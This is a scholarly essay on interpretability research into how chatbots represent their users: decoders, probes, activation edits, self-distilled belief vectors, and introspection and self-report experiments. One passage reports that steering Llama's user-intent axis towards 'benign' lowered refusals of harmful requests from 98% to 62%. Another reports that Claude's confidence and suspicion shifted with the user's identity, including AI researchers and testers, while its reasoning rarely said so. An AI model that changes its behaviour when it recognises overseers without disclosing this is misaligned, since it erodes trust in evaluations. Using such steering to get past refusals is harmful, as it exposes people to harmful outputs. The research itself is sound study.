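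Researchers should test a decoder on a case where the chatbot's assumption about the user differs from what a reader would guess. The invented company whose new staff carry grey badges would work here too. Researchers could train a chatbot to treat anyone with a grey badge as a doctor, then give its activations to a decoder copied from the chatbot before this training. If the decoder answered "doctor" whenever a user mentioned her grey badge, it could only have got that from the chatbot. The answer should be an ordinary word such as "doctor", because a decoder may fail to produce an invented word even if it reads the activations correctly.

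### Moving a user from Switzerland to Lebanon

Choi and colleagues also used the decoder to edit the chatbot's activations. To change the user's country from Switzerland to Lebanon, for example, they had GPT-5.1 write ten questions with answers that fitted Lebanon. They adjusted the activations in 20 small steps to make the decoder more likely to give these answers, put the adjusted activations back into the chatbot, and checked what it wrote about the user.

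The result depended on the decoder's design. Edits made with a decoder that read all the layers usually changed the chatbot's assumption about the user. Edits made with a decoder that read only layer 15 changed that decoder's answer but had much less effect on the chatbot. The two decoders had read the assumption about equally well, so a good reading score doesn't show that a decoder has found the information the chatbot uses.

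Even the successful edits are weak evidence for a single internal state, because they changed the model's activations for the user's message at every layer. That might have the same effect as replacing her words with those of someone from Lebanon.

In a second kind of edit, Choi and colleagues changed only a few *neurons*, the units in a network's layers. They picked 14 that strongly influenced whether the chatbot filled in "France" as the user's country, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they strengthened the France neurons while the chatbot processed the user's message, it became more likely to write "France" in her information box. The decoder's estimate for France also rose, although nothing in the decoder's training resembled this edit.

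The user's words stayed the same, so the decoder must respond to activations that carry more than a copy of her message. But strengthening these neurons could also have the same effect as adding the word "France" to the message. Testing a message like "I'm Korean and I'm setting my novel in France" could help distinguish the two explanations. If the neurons represent the user's country, strengthening them should change her apparent nationality to French. If they represent the topic, the novel should become more French while she still appears Korean.

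Choi and colleagues acknowledge that reading and editing together don't identify a unique "true" representation, which may not even be well defined. They settle for a decoder that predicts behaviour across many edits. This standard is close to the dispositional view of belief and has the same weakness, but it is sensible for a tool that shows users how a chatbot represents them.

The work on age and gender probes did not test what happens when a cue stays in the conversation but the state that the probe reads is blocked. *Reading Between the Prompts* comes closer to that test. Its probes had an extra category for users who had given no information about themselves, and the researchers steered the chatbots towards this category after conversations full of stereotypes. If the stereotypes affected answers through the state that the probe read, the steering should have weakened their effect.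 Instead, the chatbots' answers to indirect questions generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

This could mean that the stereotypes influenced the answers in another way, as a behaviour-based account predicts. But the probe had learned the "no information" category from opening greetings, and pushing the activations towards a bare greeting may not erase what the user said later. Steering towards a group that the user had named worked much better, making that group the chatbot's top guess in over 77% of conversations.

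### Two frozen copies and 128 numbers

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, a September 2026 preprint by Holmov, Huang and colleagues, builds editing into the training. It defines the chatbot's beliefs by its answers to 13 multiple-choice questions about the user, each covering one attribute. Five concern social background, such as gender and income. The others include the user's mood, how much she trusts AI, whether she means harm, and whether she wants the truth, confirmation of her opinion or help persuading someone. That last attribute is much closer to an expectation than age or gender is.

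The method uses two copies of the same chatbot, and training changes neither of them. One copy, the *teacher*, reads a conversation, and its activation $h$ at the last position passes through a matrix $A$ that compresses it from 4,096 numbers to 128:

$$v = A h.$$

The other copy, the *student*, receives a multiple-choice question about the user without the conversation. A second matrix $B$ expands the 128 numbers in $v$, and the result is added to the student's activation $h_S$ at the same layer, which becomes $h_S + Bv$. All of the student's information about this user therefore comes through $v$.

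Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, to bring the student's probabilities $\hat{b}_i$ for the possible answers close to the probabilities $b_i$ that the chatbot gives when it has read the conversation. The loss is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(b \,\|\, \hat{b}) = \sum_i b_i \log \frac{b_i}{\hat{b}_i},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the chatbot gives "low income" 0.8 and "not low income" 0.2 after reading the conversation, a student that gives each of them 0.5 has a loss of 0.19. A student that gives 0.75 and 0.25 has a loss of only 0.007.

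Holmov and colleagues trained the matrices on about 50,000 texts for each of three chatbots. They read a user's attributes from $v$ with linear probes. They edited an attribute by taking the difference between the average $v$ for two values, such as "female" and "male", and steering the chatbot with it through $B$. The table shows how often the edit changed the chatbot's answers about the targeted attribute.

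| Chatbot | Edit through the 128 numbers | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The researchers chose the best strength for each method separately. They also replaced $B$ with a random matrix of the same shape, and the trained $B$ did better on 85 of 86 edits in Llama and on most edits in the other two chatbots. So the training found places in the network where an edit has an unusually large effect on these answers.

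### A user model or an answer sheet?

The test measured whether the edits changed answers to the same 13 questions that shaped the training. Ordinary steering involved no such training, which may account for much of the difference between 78% and 21%. The figures don't show that the 128 numbers play a similar role in ordinary conversation.

The compression doesn't show it either. The 13 questions have 44 possible answers in total, and the probabilities for each question must add up to 1, so only $44 - 13 = 31$ numbers are free to vary. A vector of 128 numbers can easily hold them all. The vector could just store answers to the questionnaire, which the chatbot would never need unless somebody gave it the questionnaire. The information does have to be present in $h$ before the question arrives, but Li and colleagues' work suggests that an activation holds enough of the text for $A$ to extract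 many things that the chatbot may not use.

The chatbot's answers are also an uncertain guide to what it assumes. When Holmov and colleagues reworded the questions and reordered the options, a typical answer agreed with the most common one 72–78% of the time. Choi and colleagues' 70B chatbot did so badly on multiple-choice questions about gender that its answers were a poor basis for defining its beliefs. Holmov and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and asked about "this user" in the third person, which may have made the models less reluctant to answer.

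Ordinary replies also changed in a few examples. Lowering the user's inferred income led to cheaper travel suggestions, and other edits changed a story's main character or the choice of film. These results are promising, but each is a single example.

A further test would be to leave one attribute out of the training and see whether probes can still read it from $v$ and edits can still change it. If $v$ held only answers to the questions used in training, it would contain little about that attribute. Another test would be to run ordinary conversations with the part of the activation that $A$ reads removed, and see whether the replies fit their users less well.

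Editing the attribute for whether a user wants confirmation would be an especially useful experiment. Researchers could give Llama a question along with a user's mistaken answer, then change its representation of the user from "truth-seeking" to "confirmation-seeking". If Llama agreed with her more often, this would be the first direct evidence that an internal representation of what the user wants contributes to sycophancy. If it didn't, deference to users' assertions would look like an even better explanation.

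### When other answers change too

In Llama, editing one attribute also changed 37% of the answers about the 12 others. Edits along random directions changed 13% of the answers about the target attribute, so the general disturbance from editing probably doesn't explain all of the changes to other attributes.

A connected user model should produce some leakage. If a chatbot learns that a user is poorer than it thought, it might reasonably lower its estimate of the user's education. But it shouldn't change its guess about where the user lives from Europe to Asia because it revised its guess about their gender. An average leakage of 37% could come mostly from sensible inferences or mostly from senseless ones, so we would need the figure for each pair of attributes to tell which.

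Even a sensible pattern could come from how the researchers made the edits. Suppose 60% of the conversations labelled "low income" show a frustrated user, compared with 20% of those labelled "high income". The difference between the two groups' averages then includes 40% of the difference between frustrated and calm users. Adding it makes the chatbot represent the user as both poorer and more frustrated, even if the chatbot doesn't connect income with mood.

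Researchers could remove this effect by averaging over conversations that match on everything except income. If the edit still changed the estimate of education, the chatbot itself would be connecting the two. An even better test would be to try the edit on a user who has said she has a doctorate. A connected user model should lower its estimate of her income but not of her education, whereas a blunt edit would lower both.

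The directions for four of the attributes (good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational manner) were barely distinct, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. Holmov and colleagues infer that the chatbots represent all four on one axis and use it to classify users. But their texts combined about 27,000 ordinary conversations with 31,000 prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training. An axis that only separated these two kinds of text would line up with all four attributes. The medical study by Basu and colleagues had the same problem.

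### Users who state their attributes and users who don't

Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on messages that explicitly described the user, such as "I don't have much money", before making an unrelated request. These probes scored 0.98–0.99 on similar messages but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. The researchers conclude that artificial cues can produce representations that differ substantially from those in real conversations.

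The high scores may be misleading, though. Each attribute value had only four phrasings, and the test messages used the same phrasings with different requests. A probe could score 0.99 by recognising a few sentences, as Kwon's did when Kwon deliberately let the phrasings overlap. If this one did too, the fall to 0.4 shows that it had learned phrases, not that the chatbot represents the two kinds of user differently. The labels also changed between the tests, from what the user had stated to what the chatbot answered about her.

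In the reverse comparison, probes trained on Llama's beliefs about natural conversations scored 0.70 on new conversations of that kind and 0.72 on explicit statements. The scores on explicit statements were lower for Qwen (0.58) and OLMo (0.65), but all were well above guessing. So a direction learned from scattered hints in real conversations also responds when a user states the same information outright. A user model should have this property, and the result weakens the conclusion that the two kinds of cue have little in common.

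### Do different chatbots picture users alike?

The three chatbots seem to arrange users in a similar way. Holmov and colleagues compared them with *centred kernel alignment*, which measures how much conversations that lie close together in one model's vectors also lie close together in another's. The score is 1 when the two sets of vectors are identical except for rotation and scale. The three pairs of chatbots scored between 0.73 and 0.79, and shuffling the conversations reduced the score to 0.01.

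Shuffling is a weak comparison, however. Any two systems that encoded the topic of a conversation could easily beat the shuffled score without representing the user, because both would put questions about Python near each other and far from questions about weddings. The vectors also came from training on the same conversations and the same 13 questions.

The researchers then looked for a rotation that would translate one chatbot's vectors into another's. They tested it on conversations where the two chatbots disagreed about the user, such as when one took the user for a man and the other for a woman. The second chatbot's probe read the first chatbot's belief from the translated vector 53–54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation. This is good evidence that the vectors are partly compatible. But the researchers didn't give the translated vector to the second chatbot itself,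 so the test doesn't show that the vector would change how that chatbot treats the user.

### The user's intentions and the decision to refuse

The best evidence that these vectors affect more than questionnaire answers comes from refusals. A prompt's position on Llama's axis for user intent predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama would refuse it. When Holmov and colleagues shifted the inferred intent from harmful to benign, Llama refused 62% of a set of harmful requests instead of 98%. Random edits and edits to the user's gender also reduced refusals, but only to 87%, so about 25 points of the 36-point drop seem specific to the intent axis.

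Habits that respond only to wording can't explain this, but it is less clear what the axis represents. A harmful request is evidence that the user means harm, so malicious users and harmful text would nearly always occur together in these prompts, and editing the model's representation of either could reduce refusals. A prompt in which a forum moderator quotes a harmful post and asks whether to delete it would separate the two. Its position on the axis should indicate good intentions if the axis represents the user, and harm if it represents the text.

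Much larger chatbots don't clearly show the same effect when the user changes and nothing inside the model is edited. In *user awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 borderline requests from 280 named users, a quarter of them well-known people in AI. On average, Claude refused the well-known people about as often as ordinary users, but its manner varied more. It was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat requests as suspicious when they came from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more likely when they came from Emily Bender.

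This result doesn't contradict the one from Llama, because a famous name is different from an inferred intention. It also doesn't require a user model, since the training text may associate different names with different tones. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment with another large model, GLM-5.2, they found no significant differences in suspicion between individuals.

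## Asking the model what it assumes about the user

The simplest way to find out what a chatbot assumes about its user is to ask it, and chatbots answer such questions fluently. Suppose a woman gets help with a lesson on fractions for nine-year-olds and then asks, "What do you think I do for a living?" The chatbot will probably say she teaches primary school, and it will probably be right.

If a teacher gets help with a lesson and then asks the model what it assumes her job is, it may answer correctly by inferring her job from the conversation at that point, as anyone with the transcript could. Or it may draw on an internal state that already represented her as a teacher while it was helping with the lesson. The answer is evidence of a user model only in the second case, and its wording doesn't show which case applies.

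Researchers could show the transcript to an outsider and check whether the chatbot is any better at saying what the chatbot assumes about the user. A fresh copy of the chatbot can't serve as the outsider, because the same text and parameters would produce the same activations, including any that represent the user. The outsider has to be a different model, but two models can disagree about a user for reasons unrelated to access to an internal state.

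### Can a model predict itself?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict what it would do and a different model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same information. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, which suggests that it had some access to its own tendencies beyond the examples they shared.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised two doubts about this. First, Binder's models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection. Second, a model may predict its own behaviour better than another model can only because the two learned from different text or have different biases, which would not require introspection. When Song and colleagues asked models for judgements about language, the apparent advantage of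 self-reports mostly reflected how similar the models were to each other.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a more favourable result. On a new benchmark, frontier models seemed to have privileged access to how they would respond, without being trained for it. The ability didn't transfer easily between models or tasks.

Even a clear success would provide little evidence about user models. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that a model might predict its behaviour by simulating it, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. If a user asks, "Would you recommend a cheap hotel to me?", the chatbot could in effect generate a recommendation and describe it. Its prediction would be correct even if the recommendation came from a habitual response to the word "budget" rather than from a model of the user.

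### What makes an answer introspective

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) proposed calling a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal link connects the state to the report. This criterion doesn't require an outsider. In one of their cases, a model infers its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. If a model writes a wild sentence, rereads it and correctly concludes that its temperature is high, it meets the criterion, because the setting led to the sentence and the sentence led to the conclusion.

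However, a stranger who read the sentence could draw the same conclusion. Another 2025 paper, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, therefore sets a stricter standard, under which a model must report on itself more reliably than a third party could with any method that takes the same amount of computation.

The same difficulty arises with users. A chatbot might suggest a hostel only because it has learned to associate hostels with the word "budget". Asked later what it had assumed about the user, it might base its answer on that suggestion and say it had assumed the user was short of money. The learned association would have led to this answer without any user model being involved.

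Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that exclude this case:

- **Accuracy.** The description of the state is correct.
- **Grounding.** If the state had been different, the description would have been different too.
- **Internality.** The state affects the description inside the network, and not through text that the model has already written.
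- **Metacognitive representation.** The network registers that it is in the state before it describes it.

Lindsey explains the last condition with the example of a model whose "love" neurons an experimenter stimulates. Asked what it is thinking about, the model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes it say "love", so it names its state correctly without having recognised it. Singh and colleagues make a similar demand, pointing out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number crosses a threshold would detect interventions without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

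For user models, the last condition matters much less than grounding and internality. If a chatbot answered "a teacher" directly because of its internal state for the user's job, it would not be introspecting in Lindsey's sense, but its answer would still reveal that state, which is all that someone looking for a user model needs.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey tested Claude models from 2025 and earlier by changing their activations without changing the text. To find a direction for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activation after "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it noticed one. On some trials, Lindsey added the direction for one of 50 words to the model's activations while it processed the question and answered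 it.

An answer counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before it mentioned the concept, and named the right concept. Otherwise, it could have inferred the thought from the word "dust" in its own answer. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials with nothing planted, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, far below 20%.

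Lindsey checked whether planting a concept makes a model say yes to everything by asking unrelated questions to which the right answer was no. Opus 4.1 didn't say yes to them more often. But the prompt's explanation of the experiment seems to matter a great deal. When Lindsey asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without that explanation, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the planted concept.

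Some failures of models to report their own internal states closely resemble what happens when they are asked about users. After Lindsey planted the concept "ocean" in a model, it denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Similarly, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández found that chatbots wouldn't guess a user's race but told her a story full of Korean food.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on why a chatbot gave a particular reply. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread in the activations before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state as well as on the transcript. The claim that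 the word was intentional was false, since Lindsey had written it. A chatbot could similarly explain a reply by citing an assumption about its user that was present in the network but had nothing to do with the reply.

### A planted thought or something odd

Singh and colleagues asked whether models that pass Lindsey's test detect a change to their activations or detect only that something is unusual. They added trials that left the activations unchanged and instead used lines in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X", to push the model towards a concept.

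Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on normal trials and a fair number of detections. But they also often classified trials with the strange prompt as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues added a separate answer option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an intervention under any condition.

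Lederman and Mahowald (2026), whose study Singh and colleagues describe, found that models could detect an anomaly in their processing but couldn't reliably identify the planted concept. That would be a serious limitation for questions about users, because a chatbot that can report only an anomaly can't report whether it takes the user for a teacher or a nurse.

Other results from 2026 are more encouraging. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) reproduced the detection of planted concepts in a 32-billion-parameter open-weight Qwen model. The researchers planted a concept only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, and asked about it later. The model usually denied noticing anything, but the probabilities it gave to the possible answers shifted when a concept had been planted. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) cites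 work by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5% and correct naming of new concepts to 71.2%, with no false alarms. It is unclear whether the training revealed an ability the model already had or gave it a new one.

Garg's objection to probes for age and gender also applies to self-reports, because the words of a prompt can give away the answer to a question about activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed a model sentences with labels that depended on its own activations, then had it label new sentences. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that had only the sentences' word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words before the network processes them. The classifier did as well as the model or better.

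In a second version, the labels came from an arbitrary direction unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. This failure is less informative, because a model might be able to report meaningful states but not arbitrary ones.

### What a probe can read and a model can't say

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared what a probe could find in a model's activations with what the model could report. The task was easier than Lindsey's. The model read nine numbered sentences while the researchers disturbed the activations for one of them, and it had to say which. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

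They tested OLMo 3 32B at several points in its training. Very early, after 8.4 billion tokens, a linear probe found the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than guesses. By the end of its general training on text, before it became a chatbot, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. So a model can contain information that a probe reads almost perfectly but that the model can't yet report in its answers.

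But a model that answers correctly in this experiment may have learned only to read the traces that a strong disturbance leaves at later words. Because of these traces, the probe was right 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random parameters. The model's share of correct answers also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues moved the disturbance from the first layer to the seventh. So a chatbot that can't report an edit to its user state at one layer might be able to report it at another.

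### Adapting to a user without mentioning it

People don't usually ask chatbots what they assume, so a chatbot that adapts to its user would have to say so unprompted. Zhong and colleagues tested whether frontier models do this. In their main experiment, Claude learned who the user was from an e-mail address and a short memory file, and none of the tasks depended on the user's identity. In one task, Claude had to choose what it would do in a dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who isn't on the list, and then say how confident it was that it would really act that way.

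Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident with well-known people in AI than with ordinary users, and 5 points less confident with Amanda Askell. It also gave slightly lower marks when it graded other answers for the well-known people. But when another language model checked Claude's reasoning for mentions of the user's identity, it found them in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%).

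For some of these models, the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning, so they may have missed some mentions. But the effect on confidence was about as large when they switched the reasoning off, so it can't have depended on anything Claude wrote about the user before answering.

Given a famous user's name and profession and asked "What do you know about me?", Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned specific achievements for 61–71% of these users. This shows that the model recognised names it was given. Zhong and colleagues didn't ask how the name affected the model's confidence, so the answers don't show whether it could explain that.

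In a wider comparison of 24 models, older models mentioned the user far more often than recent ones. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, compared with under 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, was an exception among recent models. The changes in behaviour were not smaller in models that mentioned the user less.

The result was different when Zhong and colleagues gave invented users a relevant job, such as testing Claude for misaligned behaviour. For some of these users, Claude discussed the user's identity in 25% of its responses, and the identity affected its behaviour much less when Claude answered without reasoning. Part of this effect probably came through the written reasoning. Such mentions can therefore help show how an assumption about the user affects the answer, although most of the effects in the study occurred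 without them.

### The voice in which a chatbot answers

If a user asks what a chatbot assumes about her, it may reply that as an AI it makes no assumptions about people. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, September 2026) gives a reason not to take such statements literally. It compares how eight small open-weight chatbots speak about themselves with and without the *chat template*, the fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the chatbot's. With the template, 53% of their replies to questions about themselves contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", and 1% contained a claim to feel or experience something. Without it, the figures were 36% and 15%.

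Both conditions used the same parameters and questions, so the difference came from the format. In three of the chatbots, Maczan also found a direction in the activations that raised the rate of disclaimers when added and lowered it when subtracted. A random direction had little effect in two of the three but lowered the rate by 25 points in Qwen2.5-7B, so the evidence for that chatbot is weaker.

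Maczan asked about the chatbots, not their users, but a refusal to describe the user may come from the same habit of disclaiming. The form of the question matters for users too. Transluce's decoder beat direct questioning by a wide margin, mainly because the chatbot avoided naming a gender. Researchers who rely on self-reports should at least ask in several forms and count refusals separately from wrong answers. Subtracting the disclaimer direction might turn some refusals into specific answers, but the chatbot could be making those up, so researchers would still have to compare them with its behaviour.

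### Change the state and keep the conversation

The most decisive test would be to edit the state that is supposed to represent the user and check whether the chatbot's reply and its self-report change together. Suppose a user asks for help with a weekend in Lisbon, and her messages suggest that she has little money. The researcher makes two copies of the conversation and has the chatbot suggest a hotel in one and answer "What budget are you assuming for me?" in the other. The researcher then repeats both with the state for the user's income edited from low to high.

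The edit doesn't change the text, so an outsider with the transcript would give the same answer before and after it. The table shows what each combination of results would suggest.

| | The self-report changes | The self-report stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The reply changes** | Both depend on the edited state | The state shapes the reply, but the self-report has another source |
| **The reply stays the same** | The edit affects what the chatbot says about the user, but not how it treats her | The edit missed the state, or the chatbot doesn't use it here |

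The question has to be asked in a separate copy of the conversation, or the chatbot could infer its assumption from the hotel it has just suggested. The edit should cover only the user's messages, so that it doesn't act directly on the words of the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly limited their edit to the first turn.

Even then, the edit might just make the word "expensive" more likely everywhere, like the stimulation that made Lindsey's imaginary model say "love". To check for this, the researcher could ask the chatbot to give the budget as a letter from a randomly ordered list, and to repeat the user's messages word for word. Lindsey found that models could often repeat a sentence while reporting a concept planted over it. If the chatbot repeats the messages correctly but reports a different budget, the edit probably hasn't just replaced her words with someone else's.

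Changes in the reply and the self-report have to be compared conversation by conversation, because their averages can be the same whether or not the changes are related. Suppose the edit changes the reply in 60% of conversations and the self-report in 60%. If the two changes are unrelated, both will occur in about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of conversations, and exactly one of them in 48%. If both depend on the same state, they should nearly always occur in the same conversations.

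Nobody seems to have published this test for a chatbot's model of its user. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* comes close, because its edits changed Llama's answers about the user and, in a few examples, Llama's ordinary replies. But Holmov and colleagues measured the two effects separately.

### Choices and descriptions with a common source

The nearest thing to the decisive test concerns preferences that researchers trained into a model. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, taught versions of Qwen3 to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with randomly generated preferences over five attributes. For example, Gregor Samsa might give a washing machine's noise a weight of −100 and its price a weight of −50. If machine A is quieter than machine B by 0.4 of the possible range but dearer by 0.6, the difference in their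 scores is

$$(-100)(-0.4) + (-50)(0.6) = 10,$$

so the model should choose A for him. Since the weights are random, it can't guess them from common sense.

The training contained only choices. It never stated a weight or taught the model to describe its preferences. In separate conversations, Atkinson and colleagues asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model already chose well, but its answers correlated only weakly with the inferred weights, at 0.25. Later in training, the correlation rose to 0.83.

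To find out whether the accurate self-reports shared a source with the choices, the researchers trained small sets of extra weights for new characters, 32 on the early model and 32 on the late one. They estimated how much each part of these weights contributed to the model's choices and to its self-reports. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the models with accurate self-reports and 0.08 in the others.

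They checked this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that accurate descriptions can come from the same source as the behaviour they describe. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't yet determine whether a single model's descriptions and behaviour share a source, and a low score is only weak evidence that they don't.

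The experiment also suggests which states a model can report. In the models that described themselves accurately, the learned preferences began to affect the output at earlier layers. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a 14-billion-parameter model's 40 layers, its self-reports became markedly more accurate. They suggest that the information must appear early enough for the part of the model that produces descriptions to use it. If this also applies to what a model represents about its user, a state that forms in late layers could shape replies without the model being able to report it. For example, Kwon's direction for a wish for praise worked only in late layers of Qwen2.5-3B.

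Model size may be another obstacle. When all their layers were trained, the smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices well but didn't learn to describe them, and the self-reports of the 4B and 8B models even tended to be the opposite of their choices. Most experiments that edit a user state have used models of about this size. If an edit changed such a model's reply but not its self-report, the model would pass only half of the decisive test, but the cause could be poor self-reporting rather than the lack of a user model.

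### What each kind of answer is worth

A chatbot's correct answer about the user is usually weak evidence that it has an internal state representing the user. Suppose a woman writes a message that 93% of outside readers would attribute to a woman. If a chatbot that draws on such a state would say "a woman" 95% of the time, and one without it would say so as often as the readers, that answer multiplies the odds that the chatbot has the state by only $0.95/0.93 \approx 1.02$. A correct answer is stronger evidence when outside readers can't tell from the transcript, and strongest when it reflects an edit visible only in the chatbot's activations.

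A wrong answer can be much better evidence if it matches a mistake in the reply. Suppose the chatbot answers the same message in Portuguese with masculine forms and, in a separate copy without that reply, says that it takes her for a man. Only 7% of outside readers would take her for a man. If a chatbot that drew on the state behind its reply would give that answer 80% of the time, the odds that it did draw on that state rise by a factor of about 11. The outside readers are an imperfect comparison, because the chatbot might have two separate habits that misread the same word, one for grammar and one for answering questions. If one edit corrected both mistakes, separate habits would be unlikely. A wrong answer that doesn't match the reply suggests that the chatbot made it up when asked.

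A model's denial is weaker evidence than it seems. If we take Opus 4.1's results with planted concepts at face value, it reports a concept 20% of the time when one is there and never when none is. If the probability of a planted concept starts at 50%, a denial would lower it only to about 44%. A report of a concept would raise it to about 87%, even with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Nobody has measured such rates for assumptions about users, and Singh and colleagues used strange prompts and found that false alarms can be far more common in unusual conversations.

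A chatbot's silence is the weakest evidence about what it assumes about the user, because it has no particular reason to mention its assumptions while answering a question about hotels. Those assumptions are also hard to infer from its replies. Zhong and colleagues had to average about 100 responses per user to detect that Claude was a few points less confident with one person than with another.
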